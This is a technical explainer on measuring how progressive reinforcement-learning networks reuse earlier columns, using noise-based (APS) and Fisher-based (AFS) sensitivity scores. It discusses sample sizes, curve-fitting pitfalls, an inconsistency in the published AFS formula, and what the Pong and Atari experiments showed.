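Robotics researchers have reached similar numbers for tasks that a robot either completes or fails. In *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, a success rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±30 percentage points with ten episodes and ±10 with 100. The paper recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task. For Atari, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) used 30 games for each of three trained agents.

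A standard error also assumes that the sample is representative, which ten games may not be. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) played 100 games with each of their trained Atari agents. In Breakout, the scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. In Q\*bert, one kind of agent's scores formed two separate clusters, and their average, 2,425, was among the least common scores. Noise near the critical level could split Pong scores in a similar way, with the agent playing well in some games and failing in others. The average would still be a valid basis for APS, but it might be far from the score of almost every game. Clary and colleagues recommend playing many games and publishing the whole distribution of scores.

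Rare failures are especially easy to miss in a small sample. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which about 5% of training runs failed badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including no failures, in which case the average looks too good and the spread too small. They found that about 30 runs were enough to estimate the average accurately. Their runs were separately trained agents, but the same arithmetic applies to games played by one agent.

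Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 59 control tasks, 100 times per task with each of two algorithms. Only about 32% of the resulting distributions passed a test for normality. They also warn against using the standard error to measure how much performance varies, because it shrinks towards zero with more runs, however erratic the agent is. The uncertainty of an APS score depends on the standard error, but a plot of the game scores should also show their spread, for example from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

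The bootstrap handles skewed scores without a formula. For APS, the experimenter would randomly draw a new set of games from those already played at each noise level, allowing repeats, then refit both curves and recalculate the share. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the shares forms the interval. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as the default, although it can't account for rare failures missing from the sample.

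Playing more games improves the estimate for only the one trained network being tested. A general claim about what networks transfer from Pong to its Noisy version requires training several networks from different random starts. *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated control tasks, shows that results from only a few training runs can mislead. Its 95% intervals shrank from about 90% of the average score with two runs to 22% with five. On two tasks, however, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to have similar scores.

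### What the test costs

The number of games grows quickly with the number of sites. Rusu and colleagues analysed 72 three-column Atari networks with the gradient-based estimate. Testing the four hidden layers of every column with noise instead, at eight noise levels and ten games per level, would take

$$72 \times 3 \times 4 \times 8 \times 10 = 69{,}120$$

games, and 100 games per level would bring the total to 691,200. Testing the 12 feature maps in each convolutional layer separately would take 622,080 games even at ten per level, without counting the fully connected layers.

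Rusu and colleagues allowed up to 40 million decisions for each training run. If an average game takes 2,000 decisions, 69,120 games take about 138 million, or about 5% of the maximum for training 72 final columns. At 100 games per level, the test would take nearly half of that maximum. The games need no gradients and can all run in parallel, so the test is less demanding than these totals suggest.

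Spreading games evenly across noise levels is also wasteful, because games at very low or very high levels help to show the shape of the curve but do little to locate where it crosses the threshold. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, repeats only the tasks whose scores vary most, running 23 of its 42 tasks four times and the rest once. These 111 episodes gave a steadier overall score than running every task three times, which takes 126.

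An APS experimenter could use the 80 games for each site in the same way, playing three at each of the eight levels to find the approximate crossing and the other 56 at levels close to it. In the Pong example, those 56 games reduce the error in σ from 19% to about 8%, and the error in an APS of 0.50 from 0.13 to about 0.06.

### Warning signs in the curve

**The score rises again as the noise increases.** With few games per noise level, this may be chance, so the experimenter should first replay those levels. The rise can also be real. Klein shows that classifiers trained with a fixed amount of noise are most accurate when tested with that amount, and do worse with less. If the curve really crosses the threshold more than once, the experimenter needs a rule for choosing a crossing, and must apply the same rule to every column. *Standardized high-throughput evaluation of cell-based compound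 screens* takes the smallest dose at which the response crosses 50%. This suits APS, which measures how little noise is needed to halve performance, but a few unlucky games can produce an early dip that makes a site look too sensitive.

**The score may fall in two steps.** In a small image classifier that Borras and colleagues trained with multiplicative noise and without batch normalization, accuracy dropped to a plateau as the noise grew, then dropped again to the level of guessing. One logistic curve couldn't describe this, so they fitted two, one stacked on the other. A progressive network might behave similarly if weak noise disabled one route to the output and only strong noise disabled another. If the threshold lies on the plateau, the crossing is almost impossible to locate, because a slope of 2 points per unit of σ instead of 20 makes the error in σ ten times as large. It's then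 better to report the noise level for each step than to force a single value.

**If the score never halves**, the experimenter should first try stronger noise. If that fails, extending the fitted curve beyond the data would only be a guess. *Comparative evaluation of green-synthesized CeO2-rich and multi-rare-earth-containing oxide-rich nanoparticles* records such cases as "not reached" and gives no number. But in APS, the strongest noise tested still sets an upper limit on the precision. If σ = 8 doesn't halve the score, $\Lambda$ is below 1/64, and if the other column has a precision of 1, the share is below 0.016. When no column reaches the threshold, a smaller drop, such as 25%, may still allow a comparison if it is used for every column.

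**The fit can be precise even if the network never learned the task.** One of Klein's classifiers had a peak accuracy of 10% on a ten-class task, no better than guessing. The fit still returned a midpoint of 0.013 with an error that rounded to 0.0%. The error estimate only describes how well the curve matches the points, so the experimenter should also check that performance dropped substantially. *Comparison of baricitinib, upadacitinib, and tofacitinib mediated regulation of cytokine signaling* accepts a midpoint only if the drop is large enough and the curve fits well enough. It allows errors of up to a factor of eight in the dose, which would be far too loose for APS, because a factor of eight in σ is a factor of 64 in $\Lambda$.

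**The shares can change with the size of the drop.** The choice of 50% is arbitrary, so the experimenter should also calculate APS for drops of 25% and 75%. This takes no extra games if the sweep covers the whole curve. Zhou, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) made a similar check in *Adaptive Quantization for Deep Neural Network*, where they rounded the weights of image classifiers to save memory. For each layer, they measured how much rounding noise had to reach the network's last features to cause a chosen loss of accuracy. The ratios between layers hardly depended on the loss they chose. APS shares will be equally stable if one column's curve is a stretched copy of the other's, so that column 2 always needs, say, twice the σ that column 1 does. If the curves have different shapes, the shares depend on the size of the drop, and the experimenter should report them for all three drops.

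## The faster Fisher estimate and what the original experiments found

Rusu and colleagues used Average Fisher Sensitivity (AFS) on their 72 three-column Atari networks. AFS estimates the same shares as the noise test, but from gradients recorded during undisturbed play. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an activation changes, so the experimenter doesn't have to add noise. One backward pass, the calculation that training already uses to adjust the weights, gives the gradients for every layer of every column. Testing all 72 networks with noise would have taken 69,120 games, while AFS needs 720 if ten games per network supply enough screens.

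### Fisher information for activations

On each screen $s$, the network gives each action $a$ a probability $\pi(a|s)$. Fisher information measures how strongly these probabilities respond to a small change in some quantity, which here is an activation. For unit $m$, the experimenter takes the derivative of $\log \pi(a|s)$ with respect to the activation, squares it, and averages over the screens and actions that occur in play:

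$$\hat F(m,m) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(a|s)}{\partial \hat h_m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat h_m$ is the normalised activation. Rusu and colleagues don't give a formula for the normalisation, but they describe it as analogous to the noise scaling in APS. That implies dividing each activation by its standard deviation, so that $\hat h_m = h_m/s_m$.

Fisher information usually describes a network's weights, and Rusu and colleagues call their normalised version non-standard. The normalisation is needed for the same reason that APS scales its noise. Rescaling a layer changes its ordinary gradients but not the normalised ones.

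Shu and Zhu (2019) faced a similar problem in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* when they measured how classifiers respond to changes in their inputs and weights. Multiplying the inputs or weights by a constant changes the Jacobian norm, a common gradient-based measure, by the same factor. They used Fisher information to measure the size of the change itself, which makes the result independent of scale.

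For example, suppose a game has two moves, up and down, and on one screen the log-odds of moving up rise by 2 when an activation rises by one standard deviation. If $p$ is the probability of moving up, the Fisher information on that screen is $4p(1-p)$. This is 1 when the two moves are equally likely but only about 0.04 when $p$ is 0.99, because a small disturbance barely changes the probability of a move that is almost certain.

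Rusu and colleagues sum over the positions in each convolutional feature map but don't specify whether they square the derivatives before or after summing. If the derivatives at two positions are 1 and −1, squaring first gives 2, but summing first gives 0. Squaring first is correct for noise that varies independently from position to position, while summing first would suit noise that shifts the whole map by the same amount.

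### From small noise to a share

The link between AFS and APS runs through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical. If a disturbance $\delta$ changes a layer's normalised activations slightly, the divergence between the action probabilities before and after is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^T \hat F\, \delta$$

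Here $\hat F$ is the full Fisher matrix. Rusu and colleagues define its entry for units $m$ and $n$ as the average product of the two units' derivatives. The formula has no linear term in $\delta$ because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at $\delta = 0$, so its slope there is zero. *Riemannian Walk* (Chaudhry, 2018) describes this approximation as well known and shows that it underlies elastic weight consolidation, which reduces forgetting by penalising changes to the weights that old tasks depend on.

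APS noise disturbs each unit by $\sigma\varepsilon_m$, where the $\varepsilon_m$ are independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two different units, the product $\varepsilon_m\varepsilon_n$ averages zero, so all the entries off the matrix's diagonal drop out. For a single unit, $\varepsilon_m^2$ averages 1. The expected divergence is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{KL}}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \sum_m \hat F(m,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\, \text{tr}(\hat F)$$

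where the trace, written tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Rusu and colleagues compute only the diagonal, and for independent noise this loses nothing.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) generalise this step in *Beyond Activation Alignment*. They study how well an observer could detect small changes to a stimulus from a network's noisy activations. The average detectability of random changes is the trace of the product of their covariance matrix and the Fisher matrix. They prove that the averaged Fisher matrix is enough to predict this value for every covariance, and that no smaller summary would be. APS uses only one kind of covariance, that of equal and independent noise on every normalised activation, so it needs only one number per site.

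The last step needs a further assumption. Suppose that the game score halves whenever the average divergence reaches some value $D$, whichever column the noise enters. Setting $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\text{tr}(\hat F)$ equal to $D$ and solving for the critical precision gives

$$\Lambda_i^{(k)} = \frac{\text{tr}(\hat F_i^{(k)})}{2D} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{APS}(i,k) \approx \frac{\text{tr}(\hat F_i^{(k)})}{\sum_j \text{tr}(\hat F_i^{(j)})}$$

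The unknown $D$ cancels, as it did in the linear model. Suppose a layer has two units per column, with Fisher values of 8 and 1 in column 1 and 2 and 1 in column 2. The traces are 9 and 3, so the predicted shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If $D$ is 0.5, the critical precisions are also 9 and 3, and the scores halve when the noise's standard deviation is 0.33 times that of the activations for column 1 and 0.58 times for column 2.

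The backward pass adds up the effects along every route from a site to the output, including any that cancel.

### Where the approximation breaks down

#### Halving the score takes more than a small change

The quadratic formula is accurate for weak noise, but critical noise can be as strong as the signal. In the two-move game, with both moves equally likely, raising the activation by 0.1 standard deviations causes a divergence of 0.005, as the formula predicts. Raising it by two standard deviations causes a divergence of 1.3, but the formula predicts 2.0.

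The formula can also underestimate the divergence. If the probability of moving up is 0.99 and the activation falls by two standard deviations, the formula gives a divergence of 0.08, but the true value is 0.39. A well-trained agent may be nearly certain of many of its moves, so AFS can miss damage that appears only when the noise is strong enough to change those moves.

The shares stay accurate if the formula is wrong by the same factor for both columns, but not if, for example, column 1 affects nearly certain moves and column 2 affects close decisions.

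#### Units switch on and off

A gradient can't pass backward through a ReLU whose total input is below zero, so AFS doesn't measure any effect that would go through it. Strong noise can switch that ReLU on, or switch off others that were passing the signal.

Zhou and colleagues measured this effect by adding rounding noise to the weights of image classifiers. With weak noise, the squared error in the network's last features grew in proportion to the squared noise in the weights. With strong noise, it stopped growing in proportion, especially for early layers, whose errors pass through more ReLUs before reaching those features. By the time this happened in most layers, accuracy was already near zero, which suggests that the proportional rule may hold beyond the halfway point. However, these experiments added noise to the weights rather than the activations, and the networks made only one decision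 per image.

#### Errors build up during a game

AFS averages over screens from play without added noise. If noise makes a Pong agent move its paddle the wrong way, the agent sees different screens afterwards, and its activations on those screens may be more or less sensitive. Small changes to each decision can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

The effect of noise on the score also depends on when it changes the network's moves. Suppose noise in column 1 mostly changes moves made while the ball is travelling away, and noise in column 2 mostly changes moves made just before the ball arrives. The average divergence could be the same for both, but the network would lose many more points from the noise in column 2. The score would then halve at a lower divergence for column 2, which would violate the assumption that $D$ is the same for every column.

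### A problem with the printed formula

The formula that Rusu and colleagues print for AFS differs from the one derived above. They first calculate a share for each feature (a unit or a feature map), and then add these shares up:

$$\text{AFS}(i,k,m) = \frac{\hat F_i^{(k)}(m,m)}{\sum_j \hat F_i^{(j)}(m,m)}, \qquad \text{AFS}(i,k) = \sum_m \text{AFS}(i,k,m)$$

This divides feature 1 of column 1 by the total for feature 1 across all columns, feature 2 by the total for feature 2, and so on. But features with the same number in different columns have no special connection, because each column starts from its own random weights and the order of features within a layer is arbitrary.

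The layer scores also don't add up to 1. Each feature number contributes a total of 1 across the columns, so the scores add up to 12 for a layer with 12 feature maps and 256 for the fully connected layer of 256 units. Dividing by the number of features corrects the totals, but the pairing still distorts the result.

With the Fisher values from the earlier example, the printed formula gives column 1 a score of 8/10 + 1/2 = 1.3 and column 2 a score of 2/10 + 1/2 = 0.7. Dividing by two gives shares of 0.65 and 0.35, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 from the traces. Swapping the order of column 2's features changes column 1's share to 0.61, although the network and the traces stay the same.

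The distortion is worse when one feature dominates, because no feature can contribute more than 1 to its column's score. Suppose column 1 has eight feature maps, one with a Fisher value of 100 and seven with a value of 1, and all eight maps in column 2 have a value of 1. Column 1's share is 0.93 using the traces but only 0.56 using the printed formula after rescaling, because the formula gives each of the seven weak pairs as much weight as the strong one.

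The formula can also fail completely. If neither column uses its third feature, the formula divides zero by zero. If the columns have different widths, some features have no counterpart in the other column. In the robot-arm experiments by Rusu and colleagues, for instance, the first convolutional layer had 16 feature maps in the column trained in simulation and 8 in the columns trained on the robot.

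At least one of the published results can't have come from this formula. Rusu and colleagues report AFS values for the eight first-layer feature maps of a single-column Pong network, and only one map has a substantial value. With one column, the printed formula divides each Fisher value by itself, so every map that has any effect would score exactly 1. Rusu and colleagues must have normalised these values in another way, which they don't describe, so it is unclear which formula produced the other AFS results.

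Anyone calculating AFS today should add up the Fisher values within each column before dividing. To score single features, they can divide each feature's Fisher value by the total for the whole layer. In the two-unit example, this gives 0.67 and 0.08 for column 1 and 0.17 and 0.08 for column 2, which add up to the columns' shares of 0.75 and 0.25.

### A hybrid from network compression

The method that Zhou and colleagues developed in 2017 combines a measured drop in performance, as in APS, with a small-noise estimate, as in AFS. Layers differ in how much rounding they tolerate, so the method stores each layer's weights with its own number of bits:

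1. Add noise to one layer's weights until accuracy falls by a fixed amount, and record the squared error that this causes in the network's last features. This is the layer's tolerance. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range that must contain the answer, finds the right noise level quickly.
2. Round the same layer's weights to a fixed number of bits, such as ten, and record the squared error in the last features again.
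3. Calculate the error for other numbers of bits from the rule that removing one bit multiplies the squared error by four.
4. Divide each error by the layer's tolerance to estimate the damage, add up the damage over all layers, and choose the numbers of bits that give the smallest network for a given total.

At the same accuracy, this method compressed networks 20–40% more than giving every layer the same number of bits. Measuring the tolerances took about 15 minutes for AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, and about six hours for the much deeper ResNet-50.

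The tolerances also test the assumption that performance halves at the same internal disturbance for every layer. The experiment used a drop of 28 percentage points, about half of AlexNet's 57% accuracy. The first six layers all had the same tolerance, but the seventh layer's was 2.5 times as high and the eighth's almost four times. Zhou and colleagues think noise from an early layer does more harm for the same total error because it passes through more layers and arrives spread over fewer independent directions. They found the same pattern in three other networks, where only the last one or two layers had clearly higher tolerances.

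The assumption held for most layers of these classifiers but failed near the output. It hasn't been similarly tested in progressive networks, where noise from different columns also takes different routes to the output.

An experimenter could adapt the method to APS by finding the critical noise level once for each column and recording the KL divergence there. Suppose the traces are 9 and 3, as before, but the score halves at a divergence of 0.25 for column 1 and 0.5 for column 2. Dividing each trace by twice its divergence gives critical precisions of 9/0.5 = 18 and 3/1 = 3, so column 1's share is 0.86 instead of 0.75. The experimenter could then use the recorded divergences to calibrate gradient-based estimates for similar networks, with occasional noise tests to check that the divergences still apply.

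### How much the networks gained from earlier tasks

Rusu and colleagues compared progressive networks with several alternatives. The table shows transfer as a percentage, where 100 means performance equal to that of a single column trained only on the target game. Each result averages the best three of 25 training runs with different random starts and settings, so it reflects good runs rather than typical ones.

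| Network | Pong variants, mean (median) | Atari games, mean (median) | 3D mazes, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column, only the output layer fine-tuned | 35 (7) | 41 (21) | 88 (85) |
| One column, all layers fine-tuned | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |
| Progressive, two columns | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |
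| Progressive, three columns | 222 (183) | 140 (111) | – |
| Progressive, four columns | – | 141 (116) | – |

The row with a random first column is a control, because that column has learned nothing. On the Pong variants, it still raised the average to 134%, so some of the benefit of a second column comes from the larger network or from random features. The rise from 134% to 209% is better evidence that the networks used what the first column had learned. On the Atari games, a random column didn't help.

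The progressive networks' mean of 491% in the mazes is far above their median of 115%, so a few very large gains account for most of the mean. Rusu and colleagues published no sensitivity scores for the mazes.

### How well the two scores agreed

Rusu and colleagues calculated both APS and AFS for two-column networks trained on the Pong variants. They display the shares for each layer side by side and call them "highly similar", but give no measure of agreement. They also show the underlying noise curves for one layer, the second convolutional layer of the network trained on ordinary Pong and then Noisy Pong.

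With only ten games per noise level, APS can have a standard error of about 0.13 when the shares are nearly equal. The comparison can therefore show that the two scores agree on which column dominates a layer, but it can't detect small differences. It also covers only Pong, which is simple enough that one column may dominate many layers, and even a rough estimate would be right in those layers.

The agreement between the scores supports using AFS in place of APS on networks like these. It doesn't show that either score identifies the parts that perform the computation, because both measure sensitivity to small or moderate disturbances, and gradient-based scores and ablation have sometimes disagreed in other networks. The noise tests support the findings about whole layers in Pong, but the findings about single feature maps and all the findings about the other Atari games are based on AFS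 alone.

### What Pong networks reused

The Pong networks had two convolutional layers, which Rusu and colleagues describe as low-level and mid-level vision, followed by a fully connected layer. The second column reused different layers depending on how the game had changed.

When the network moved from ordinary Pong to the horizontally flipped game, it reused both convolutional layers but largely relearned the fully connected one. This fits how the layers work. A convolutional filter responds to a pattern wherever it appears, so it can still detect the ball and paddle after a flip. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position, and the flip changes the positions of the features it uses.

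The network reused the first convolutional layer and learned new features in the second when it transferred from ordinary Pong to the Zoom version. Rusu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The reason may be that second-layer features cover larger areas, so they depend more on the sizes of objects and the distances between them.

When the network moved from ordinary Pong to the Noisy version, it learned some new features in the first convolutional layer. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the filter it had learned on the clean game didn't work well enough on the noisy picture.

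The network reused both convolutional layers when it moved from the Noisy version to ordinary Pong. Transfer therefore depended on task order, since features that worked on noisy pictures also worked on clean ones, but the reverse was only partly true.

These explanations are plausible, but Rusu and colleagues didn't test them separately. For the Noisy version, they could have trained first columns on pictures with different amounts of noise and checked whether the first layer's share rose steadily.

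#### One feature map out of eight

Judging by their AFS scores, the Pong networks also used very little of their first layer. In a one-column network trained on ordinary Pong, only one of the eight first-layer feature maps had much effect on the policy, and the two-column networks relied on the same map.

Its filter covers both space and time, since the network sees several recent frames at once. The filter responds to movement and also to things that stay still, because it has what Rusu and colleagues call a considerable "temporal DC component". They conclude that this one filter is enough to detect the ball's motion and the paddle's position in the original, flipped and zoomed games.

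No one has published a noise test of this result. The test would be easy to run because it needs only two noise curves, one with noise in the dominant map and one with noise in the other seven. If AFS is right, noise in the seven should hardly affect the score, even when it is as strong as their signal. The result also affects how to interpret a layer's share, because a high share for column 1 in the first convolutional layer may come from a single map. In that case, saying that "the network reused low-level vision" would make the transfer sound broader than it was.

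### The best Atari results came from mixing old and new features

In the wider Atari test, progressive networks learned eight of the twelve target games faster than a single new column did, and learned two of them more slowly. Fine-tuning a whole network helped in only five. Starting from Seaquest, for example, slowed a fine-tuned network's learning of Gopher but not a progressive network's, perhaps because a progressive network can ignore features that don't help. On Boxing, adding more source columns increased the benefit considerably.

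Rusu and colleagues calculated AFS for 72 three-column networks to find out what separated good transfer from bad. The number matches six ordered pairs of the three source games times twelve target games. For each network, they averaged the final column's AFS over its three convolutional layers to measure how much the network relied on newly learned visual features, then compared this average with the transfer score.

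Transfer was best in networks that used features from both source columns and added new ones. The networks with the worst transfer depended completely on the source columns' convolutional layers and had learned no new visual features. Networks that relied heavily on new features also did less well than those with a mixture.

Relying entirely on old features was associated with poor results, which may seem odd because a network should benefit from having useful features ready-made. Rusu and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The old features may have led training quickly to a mediocre solution that small adjustments couldn't improve. Or they may have been good enough to play the game passably, so the agent never explored the moves that would have taught it to play better.

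#### Does the mixture cause good transfer?

The evidence is a correlation, and several things could explain it. Training may have gone badly for some other reason, leaving the final column undeveloped and its share low. The choice of game could also affect both measurements. For example, a network learning a game that looks nothing like the sources might need new features and gain little from the old ones.

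The 72 networks aren't independent either. They share three source games and twelve targets, so a few unusual games could shape the whole pattern. Rusu and colleagues plot the results but don't report testing whether a peaked curve fits better than a straight line or no trend.

Transfer also depends on the whole learning curve, whereas AFS describes only the trained network. A network might learn quickly by using old features and then replace them with new ones, in which case its AFS would reflect only the new ones.

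An experiment could settle the question by training several copies of each network with different penalties on the lateral weights, to vary how much they relied on new features. If a mixture of old and new features still gave the best transfer within each pair of source and target games, differences between games couldn't explain it.

### Larger networks used a smaller proportion of their features

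Rusu and colleagues also used AFS to measure how much of a network is used as it grows. In the second convolutional layer, Atari networks with two, three and four columns have 12, 24 and 36 feature maps in their source columns. Rusu and colleagues sorted each network's source maps by AFS from highest to lowest, then averaged the sorted values over all networks of the same size.

As the number of columns rose, the network relied on a smaller proportion of the source maps. The other layers showed similar results. The final column's own maps also became less important overall, and fewer of them had high scores. Rusu and colleagues concluded that it should be possible to remove many lateral connections, which would limit how many parameters each new task adds.

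However, part of this pattern could come from how AFS divides each layer, because an equal share shrinks with every added column. A fall in the final column's total is therefore informative only if it is larger than this shrinkage. The unscaled Fisher values would show whether it is.

The proportion of source maps a network uses can fall while the number stays the same. For example, 6 of 12 maps is 50%, and 6 of 24 is 25%. The larger network would have more maps to remove, so the argument for pruning still holds, but the lower proportion wouldn't show that each task needs fewer old features than the last.

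Rusu and colleagues didn't remove any connections to check this. AFS describes the effect of small disturbances, and deleting a map is a much larger change, so a map with a low score is a good candidate for pruning, but the network may still need it. The direct test is to delete the lowest-scoring maps in order and replay the games after each step.

### Later use of the scores

Neither APS nor AFS seems to be widely used. Ten searches of the web and preprint archives found no other paper that uses either score, though they could have missed an occasional use.

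Even DeepMind's own follow-up didn't report them. Rusu and colleagues trained a first column to reach for a target with a simulated robot arm, then added a smaller second column and trained it on the real robot for about four hours. The combined network scored 34, while new networks trained only on the robot never earned any reward. The second column's output weights started at zero, and the connections from the first column's last hidden layer started with the weights that had worked in simulation, so at the start of training the first column would have had a share of 1 in every hidden layer. Repeating the calculation during training would have shown which features learned in simulation the second column replaced, and when.

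Hagerer, Moeed and colleagues tested progressive networks on language tasks, such as finding the names of diseases in medical text, in *An Evaluation of Progressive Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2020). The networks beat fine-tuning on all eight datasets. Adding a second source column made little difference on the three datasets where they tried it, with scores changing from 74.0 to 74.3, from 84.8 to 84.0 and from 85.6 to 85.7. The scores alone don't show whether the networks ignored the second column or used it in place of features they already had from the first. AFS could have helped tell these cases apart, but Hagerer and colleagues didn't use it. Kushawaha and colleagues, who trained gated progressive networks for robots in 2026, compared the sizes of the columns' signals instead of using AFS.

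Neither score is informative for networks with a single column, which may have limited their use. The underlying ideas have continued separately under other names. Ren and colleagues use weak activation noise to measure how typical an image is of what the network has learned. Shu and Zhu use Fisher information to find unusual images and the most vulnerable areas within an image. Neither method calculates each column's share of the sensitivity.

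## Ranking layers against one another

The shares that Rusu and colleagues calculate compare columns only within a layer, so ranking layers requires the undivided critical precision, Λ. But a layer's Λ also depends on how the layer stores its signal, how many layers follow it and how the experimenter sets the noise, so equally necessary layers can have very different values.

### Two equally necessary layers

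Suppose a network passes a single number, with a variance of 1, through two layers. The first layer holds the number in one unit, and the second holds it in 100 identical copies. The output is the average of the copies. Removing either layer cuts the output off from the input, so the network needs both.

Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in the first layer's single unit reaches every copy, so averaging doesn't reduce it, and the output's error has variance $\sigma^2$. Independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the second layer's 100 copies mostly averages out and leaves an error with variance $\sigma^2/100$. If performance halves at an error variance of 0.25, the critical noise levels are 0.25 for the first layer and 25 for the second, so the second layer tolerates 100 times the noise variance. The critical precisions are the reciprocals of these levels, 4 and 0.04.

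The copying causes this difference, not the number of units. Suppose that a linear layer has uncorrelated units with outgoing weights $a_m$ and variances $v_m$. Scaled noise then gives the output $y$ an error with variance

$$\sigma^2\sum_m a_m^2v_m = \sigma^2\,\text{Var}(y)$$

This holds for one unit or 100, so all such layers have the same Λ if they lead to the same output. The 100 copies are an exception because their signals are perfectly correlated but their noise is not.

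Correlation can also make a layer more fragile. Suppose the output is the difference between two units, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The difference has a variance of 0.2, but noise on the two units gives it an error variance of $2\sigma^2$. This is ten times the error variance from scaled noise on a single unit that held the difference directly.

Analog chips compute with physical quantities such as currents, which adds noise to every operation. Their designers can deliberately duplicate units to reduce the effect of this noise. Maksimov and colleagues replaced each unit in a noisy layer with three identical ones and averaged their outputs. Accuracy rose, though less when the noise was in an early layer. They state that using $m$ copies reduces the variance by a factor of $m^2$, but averaging independent noise reduces it only by a factor of $m$.

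*CiMBA* (2025) describes an analog chip for reading DNA sequences. The network's first convolutional layer was highly sensitive to noise because each of its sums draws on only five memory cells, so little of the noise averages out. The designers moved that layer to digital circuits. Its sensitivity justified protecting it, but doesn't show that it contributed more to the network's output than other layers did.

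### Does noise grow or fade with depth?

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that noise grows as it passes through a network's layers. They fed a curve of gradually changing inputs through a network and measured the curve's length after each layer. A longer curve means that small differences between neighbouring inputs have grown. In networks with random weights above a certain size, the length grew exponentially with depth. The same reasoning applies to a disturbance that starts inside the network, so noise in an early layer should do more harm than noise in a later one, because it passes through more layers.

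In a convolutional network trained to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, adding noise of magnitude 0.25 to the first layer's weights cut accuracy by 70 percentage points. The same noise in the fifth layer's weights cut it by barely 2.

However, exponential growth isn't typical of networks before training. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, proved that with the standard starting weights, whose variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to each unit, the expected length shrinks slightly with depth:

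$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{output length}}{\text{input length}}\right] \approx C\,e^{-5S/8}\sqrt{n_L/n_0}$$

Here $n_0$ and $n_L$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs, $C$ is close to 1, and $S$ is the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. With ten hidden layers of 20 units and equal numbers of inputs and outputs, $S$ is 0.5 and the ratio is about 0.73. Hanin and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to a missing factor of 2 in the earlier formula. The length does grow if the weights are larger. Over 20 layers, making them 10% larger multiplies the length by 6.7 (1.1 per layer), and making them 10% smaller multiplies it by 0.12.

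Training can produce such weights. In the CIFAR-10 network that Raghu and colleagues studied, exponential growth was absent at the start and appeared only after the weights had increased during training. Batch normalization reduced this growth in a second network.

#### Evidence that noise fades

By contrast, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, found that the relative error caused by noise at one layer shrank rapidly through the later layers of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise with 10% of the length of the layer's input to that input, then measured the relative error in each later layer.

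Their explanation uses a quantity they call noise sensitivity. For a layer or group of layers $M$ with input $x$, it is

$$\psi(M,x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|M(x+\eta\|x\|)-M(x)\|^2}{\|M(x)\|^2}\right]$$

where $\eta$ is a vector of independent random numbers with variance 1. The numerator is the squared error in the output, and the denominator is the squared size of the output without noise. If $M$ is a matrix of weights, the formula simplifies to

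$$\psi(M,x) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2\,\|x\|^2}{\|Mx\|^2}$$

where $\|M\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The noise spreads evenly over all directions, so its effect depends on all the weights, while the signal's effect depends on how strongly the matrix responds to that particular input.

For example, suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 1, so its squared weights sum to 10. For the input (1, 0), the squared output is 9 and the noise sensitivity is 10/9, or about 1.1. For the input (0, 1), the squared output is 1 and the sensitivity is 10. A layer that passed both inputs on unchanged would have a sensitivity of 2, the number of inputs, and would keep the relative error the same. In the example layer, noise at 10% of the input's length becomes an error of about 7% for (1, 0) and 22% for (0, 1).

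The same formula applies to averaging 100 copies of a value. Each weight is 1/100, so the squared weights sum to 0.01. If every copy is 1, the squared input length is 100 and the squared output is 1, so the sensitivity is 0.01 × 100 / 1 = 1. Passing the 100 inputs on unchanged would give a sensitivity of 100, so averaging cuts the relative noise variance 100-fold.

Noise fades in a trained network if the signal lies in directions that the weights amplify strongly. This would make early layers more tolerant of activation noise, since noise added there passes through more layers in which it can fade.

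#### How both results can be true

One group measured the length of a curve, which is an absolute quantity, while the other measured noise sensitivity, which compares the error with the signal. In a ReLU network without biases, making all weights 10% larger multiplies both a disturbance and the activations by 6.7 over 20 layers, so the relative error does not change.

Any ranking based on unscaled noise depends partly on the size of each layer's activations. If activations grow from layer to layer, noise of a fixed variance is weaker relative to the signal in later layers, so early layers look more fragile even if the network carries relative errors through unchanged. Scaling the noise to each layer's activations removes this effect.

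Noise in weights also behaves differently from noise in activations. A disturbed weight in a convolutional filter distorts the whole feature map in the same way on every image, while activation noise is independent at each position. If a later layer averages a map over 400 positions, it reduces the variance of activation noise 400-fold but doesn't reduce an error that all the positions share. The weight experiment on CIFAR-10 therefore can't predict how the same layers would rank under the activation noise that APS uses.

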